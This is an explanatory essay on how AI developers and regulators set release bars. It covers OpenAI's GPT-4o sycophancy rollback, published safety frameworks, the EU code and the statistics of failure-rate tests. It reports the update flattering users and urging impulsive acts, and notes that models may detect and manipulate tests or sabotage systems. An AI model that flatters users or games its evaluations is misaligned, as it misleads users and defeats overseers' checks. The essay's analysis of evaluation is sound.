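OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks a new model version went through. Automated tests measured its personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. Staff who knew the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave, talked to the model and formed an impression of it. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, though it used those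 results more to track progress than to stop a launch. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

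The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The release checks included no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it.

OpenAI had to weigh users' approval of the update against testers' unease about it, and decided to release it on 24 and 25 April. The new version endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

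OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and made invented facts, deception, and problems with reliability or personality possible grounds for blocking a launch. It promised to act on indirect measurements or testers' judgements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It did not announce a maximum acceptable level of sycophancy.

This case shows that users can like a version that breaks the developer's own written standard, but a single case can't show how often this happens. To estimate that, one would need to know how many other updates pleased users and caused no trouble, and how often testers felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but examined only this failure in its account.

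The case also gives less support to absolute labels than it might seem to. A thumbs-up is an absolute label, since it judges a single response, and training on thumbs-ups probably made the problem worse because users were applying a different standard from the Model Spec. OpenAI describes the update as noticeably more sycophantic than its predecessor, so a relative rule against any increase in sycophancy would have blocked it. But OpenAI would have had to measure sycophancy to apply either that rule or a fixed limit.

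### Bars in developers' safety frameworks

For the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, developers publish frameworks that describe when they will hold a model back. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A framework could set a maximum failure rate, a level of capability that triggers extra safeguards, or a requirement that the model be no worse than an earlier model or a competitor's. OpenAI and Anthropic each combine several of these.

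OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High and Critical levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical must have them during development too. The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still calls it the foundation of its approach to severe risks. OpenAI has applied the approach to the hacking abilities of its recent model Astra.

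The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 uses similar thresholds. One is a model's ability to significantly help a person with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic already has safeguards for this, called ASL-3, which include security measures against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests.

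| Where the bar applies | Operative words | Kind of bar |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, models with High capability | Risks must be "sufficiently minimized" | Capability threshold, followed by a fixed standard with no number |
| Anthropic, recommendations for the whole industry | Developers should make a "strong argument" for safety | Capability threshold, followed by a fixed standard with no number |
| Anthropic, safeguards against weapons misuse | "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | No worse than before |
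| Anthropic, if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards | "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors" | No worse than competitors |

When a model reaches a capability threshold, it needs stronger safeguards, but it hasn't failed. Somebody then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, but a critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. The framework therefore describes a standard for safeguards without setting a passing score.

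In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which evaluations would decide whether a model had reached a threshold, because such tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. Its present policy instead calls for an argument supported by the best evidence available at the time. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

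One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, does include a number. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of that automation. This is a relative measure, because Anthropic compares the speed with both the rate expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate in the past. If AI tools greatly increased progress while other sources of progress dried up, overall progress might continue at the same rate instead of accelerating, and Anthropic says that for this reason it would not treat the threshold as crossed.

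Risk can also rise even when safeguards stay at least as strong as before. The same filters and locks might suffice for one model but not for a more capable successor, because a person who got past them would gain more.

### When the bar depends on competitors

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, set a bar that did not depend on other companies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do useful safety research.

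The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research, the policy also includes commitments that depend on the competition. If Anthropic clearly has the lead, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with models at that level have such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

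None of these commitments requires a delay when Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one close competitor has weak safeguards. Total risk could be highest in that situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. A standard that looks fixed when OpenAI evaluates a single model could therefore change because of another developer's release.

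### Acceptable risk under the EU code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale harms such as a major cyberattack). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act doesn't make clear what this requires in practice. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the code must write down how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify the method. For four risks (mass-casualty weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and people can get around safeguards. It may go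 ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The developer chooses the acceptable level of risk, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. But it must confirm its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, which makes it harder to adjust the bar to fit a disappointing result. It also has to tell the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that justification. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk is valuable in itself because it "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". A company can avoid that decision if the rule only requires each model to match the last one.

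The code also contains such a relative rule. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- There is no known difference in its behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

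A developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the code normally requires. It can also skip the six-monthly update of its report if the model meets these conditions for every risk the developer has identified.

How much this rule guarantees depends on the reference model. If the reference model has gone through the whole assessment and its risks were found acceptable, it ties the comparison to an absolute standard. But a model that was on the market before the chapter came out can also serve as the reference without having gone through that assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This condition is weaker than passing the assessment, since the developer may lack grounds for concern only because nobody looked for them.

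A developer might try to use each similar model as the reference for the next. The wording seems to rule out using newer models that skipped part of the assessment, because a reference model must have gone through all of it. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to fully assess any model that relied on it. During those months, a model can stay on the market even though the comparison that justified its lighter assessment no longer holds.

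The security rules use a different comparison. They exempt a model if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because thieves would gain little by stealing the weaker one. This bar is relative to the rest of the industry, so a developer's duties can shrink because another company has published a stronger model.

### The American minimum standards

In late September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

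The accord gave no dates, but the White House announced deadlines on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. It then has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place.

In early December, the minimum standards had been promised but were not yet in place. The White House described them as "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and ensure that the models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the announced deadlines commits the companies to a common failure rate or level of risk.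 A company could meet the January deadline with a strict limit, a lax one, or a rule that each model must do no worse than the last.

Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline. Even a prompt audit would have limits if the auditor checked only whether a company had followed its own standard, because that standard could be too low.

### How many trials a fixed bar needs

Suppose a company does set a number, and decides that a model may give dangerous advice in fewer than one in 1,000 answers. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

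P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

A model that fails in 0.1 per cent of trials has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, and a model that fails more often has a smaller chance. If no failures occur in 3,000 trials, the developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. More generally, the upper limit at that confidence level after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so the developer would need about three million such trials to show that a model fails less than once in a million answers. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4,700 trials to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

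A failure rate of 0.1 per cent can still mean many dangerous answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. If one in 100 of them had asked one question a week of the kind tested, that rate would have produced 5,000 dangerous answers a week.

The calculation holds only if the results on different prompts are independent. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 100 variations on each of 30 questions, and the model always gets either all the variations of a question right or all of them wrong. The developer then has 30 independent trials, and a result with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 9.5 per cent.

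The prompts must also resemble real use, and they seldom do. Suppose a model fails on 0.05 per cent of short questions but on 2 per cent of long, emotional conversations, which make up a twentieth of its real use. Its overall failure rate is about 0.15 per cent, so it would miss the bar, but a test made up of short questions could suggest that it passes. Prompts written to provoke failures can instead make a model look more dangerous than it is for ordinary users. Anthropic says models may also increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate them. More trials of the same kind would not correct any of these errors.

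Mistakes by the judge matter more when failures are rare. If an AI judge misses one dangerous answer in five, 3,000 apparently clean trials put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.125 per cent instead of 0.1. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a perfect model has only a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 trials. People would have to check the flagged answers before the developer could use the result to block a release.

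### Releasing an unsafe model and blocking a safe one

A test that demands no failures at all is hard on good models as well as bad ones. Here is how often models with different true failure rates would pass two tests of the same bar, 0.1 per cent:

| True failure rate | 3,000 trials, no failures allowed | 30,000 trials, up to 20 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | more than 99% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 92% |
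| 0.1% | 5% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | almost never |

A model that is twice as safe as the bar requires would fail the smaller test 78 per cent of the time. The larger test blocks far fewer such models but is about as strict with models that just meet the bar. A developer can therefore reduce both kinds of error by running more trials.

Repeated testing weakens the bar. Suppose a model's true failure rate is exactly 0.1 per cent, and after each failed test the developer makes a trivial change and tries again with 3,000 new prompts. The chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 40 per cent. Reporting every attempt would let an outsider account for the repeated testing.

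Passing a test at 95 per cent confidence also does not make a model 95 per cent likely to be safe. If nine in ten candidate models fail once in 1,000 answers and the rest fail once in 10,000, about 38 per cent of the models that pass the smaller test will come from the worse group.

How sure a developer should be that a model is safe before releasing it depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do, as it does when examiners choose a cut score. If releasing an unsafe model is 50 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the developer should release a model only when it is more than 98 per cent sure the model is safe. The ratio will vary with the risk. OpenAI could take back its GPT-4o update in about a day, although that did not undo any harm to people who had acted on its advice. A delay would have made users wait a few weeks for an update that the company had expected to be fairly subtle.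 If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, withdrawing it afterwards achieves little, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

Blocking a safe model also has downsides, which a company's critics may never see. If the new version of a medical chatbot gives fewer wrong doses than the old one, every week of delay leads to more wrong doses.

### Whether "no worse" is good enough

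A fixed bar can stop a safer model from replacing a worse one, which is a strong argument for relative bars. Suppose the current model fails on 1 per cent of questions about doses, the new one fails on 0.5 per cent, and the limit is 0.1 per cent. A developer that applies the limit only to new releases will block the new model and leave users with one that fails twice as often. A rule of "no worse than the previous model" would allow the new model's release. The developer could instead apply the limit to both models and withdraw the old one, but some users might then turn to a worse source of advice.

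Relative bars can also be easier to measure. Suppose the old model fails on 10 per cent of a set of deliberately difficult prompts and the new one fails on 5 per cent. Neither figure is the failure rate in real use, but if the prompts exaggerate both models' failure rates by the same factor, the new model's real failure rate is also half the old one's. With 3,000 prompts per model, a difference of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

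This advantage disappears when failures are rare. If the old model fails 0.1 per cent of the time and the new one 0.2 per cent, 3,000 prompts would produce about three failures from the old model and six from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer that releases the new model because the test found no significant difference would be treating the test's failure to detect one as evidence of safety. Even when the common factor cancels, the comparison leaves the actual level of safety unknown, much as comparisons between replies do.

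Comparisons with competitors also rely on the argument that regulators and companies should care about the difference a release makes to overall risk. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that its systems pose relatively less risk given the risk that other systems unavoidably pose. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, paraphrases the excuse as "you should see the other guy".

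The argument works better for some dangers than for others. If a criminal can already get the same help from a rival's model, releasing another model that offers it adds little risk. But if the danger is that a model will sabotage the systems it works on, each company's model adds a new source of risk. Suppose six companies each run a system with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Each company can truthfully say its system is no worse than the others, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is nearly 6 per cent.

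The word "unavoidably" is also open to challenge. When two companies are developing models, each company's model is part of the background for the other, so each could use the other's model to justify a release it would not otherwise defend.

Anthropic has put some checks on this reasoning. It says it will disclose when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These checks make the level of risk more visible and the decision harder to take casually, but they don't set a level of risk at which Anthropic must decide not to proceed.

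A series of "no worse" decisions can also let standards slip. Suppose a test can't detect an increase of a tenth in the failure rate, and each of ten successive models fails a tenth more often than the one before. Every release passes, but the failure rate grows 2.6-fold, for example from 0.1 per cent to 0.26 per cent. Comparing every release with the first model instead of the previous one would reveal the increase, but would still permit whatever failure rate the first model had.
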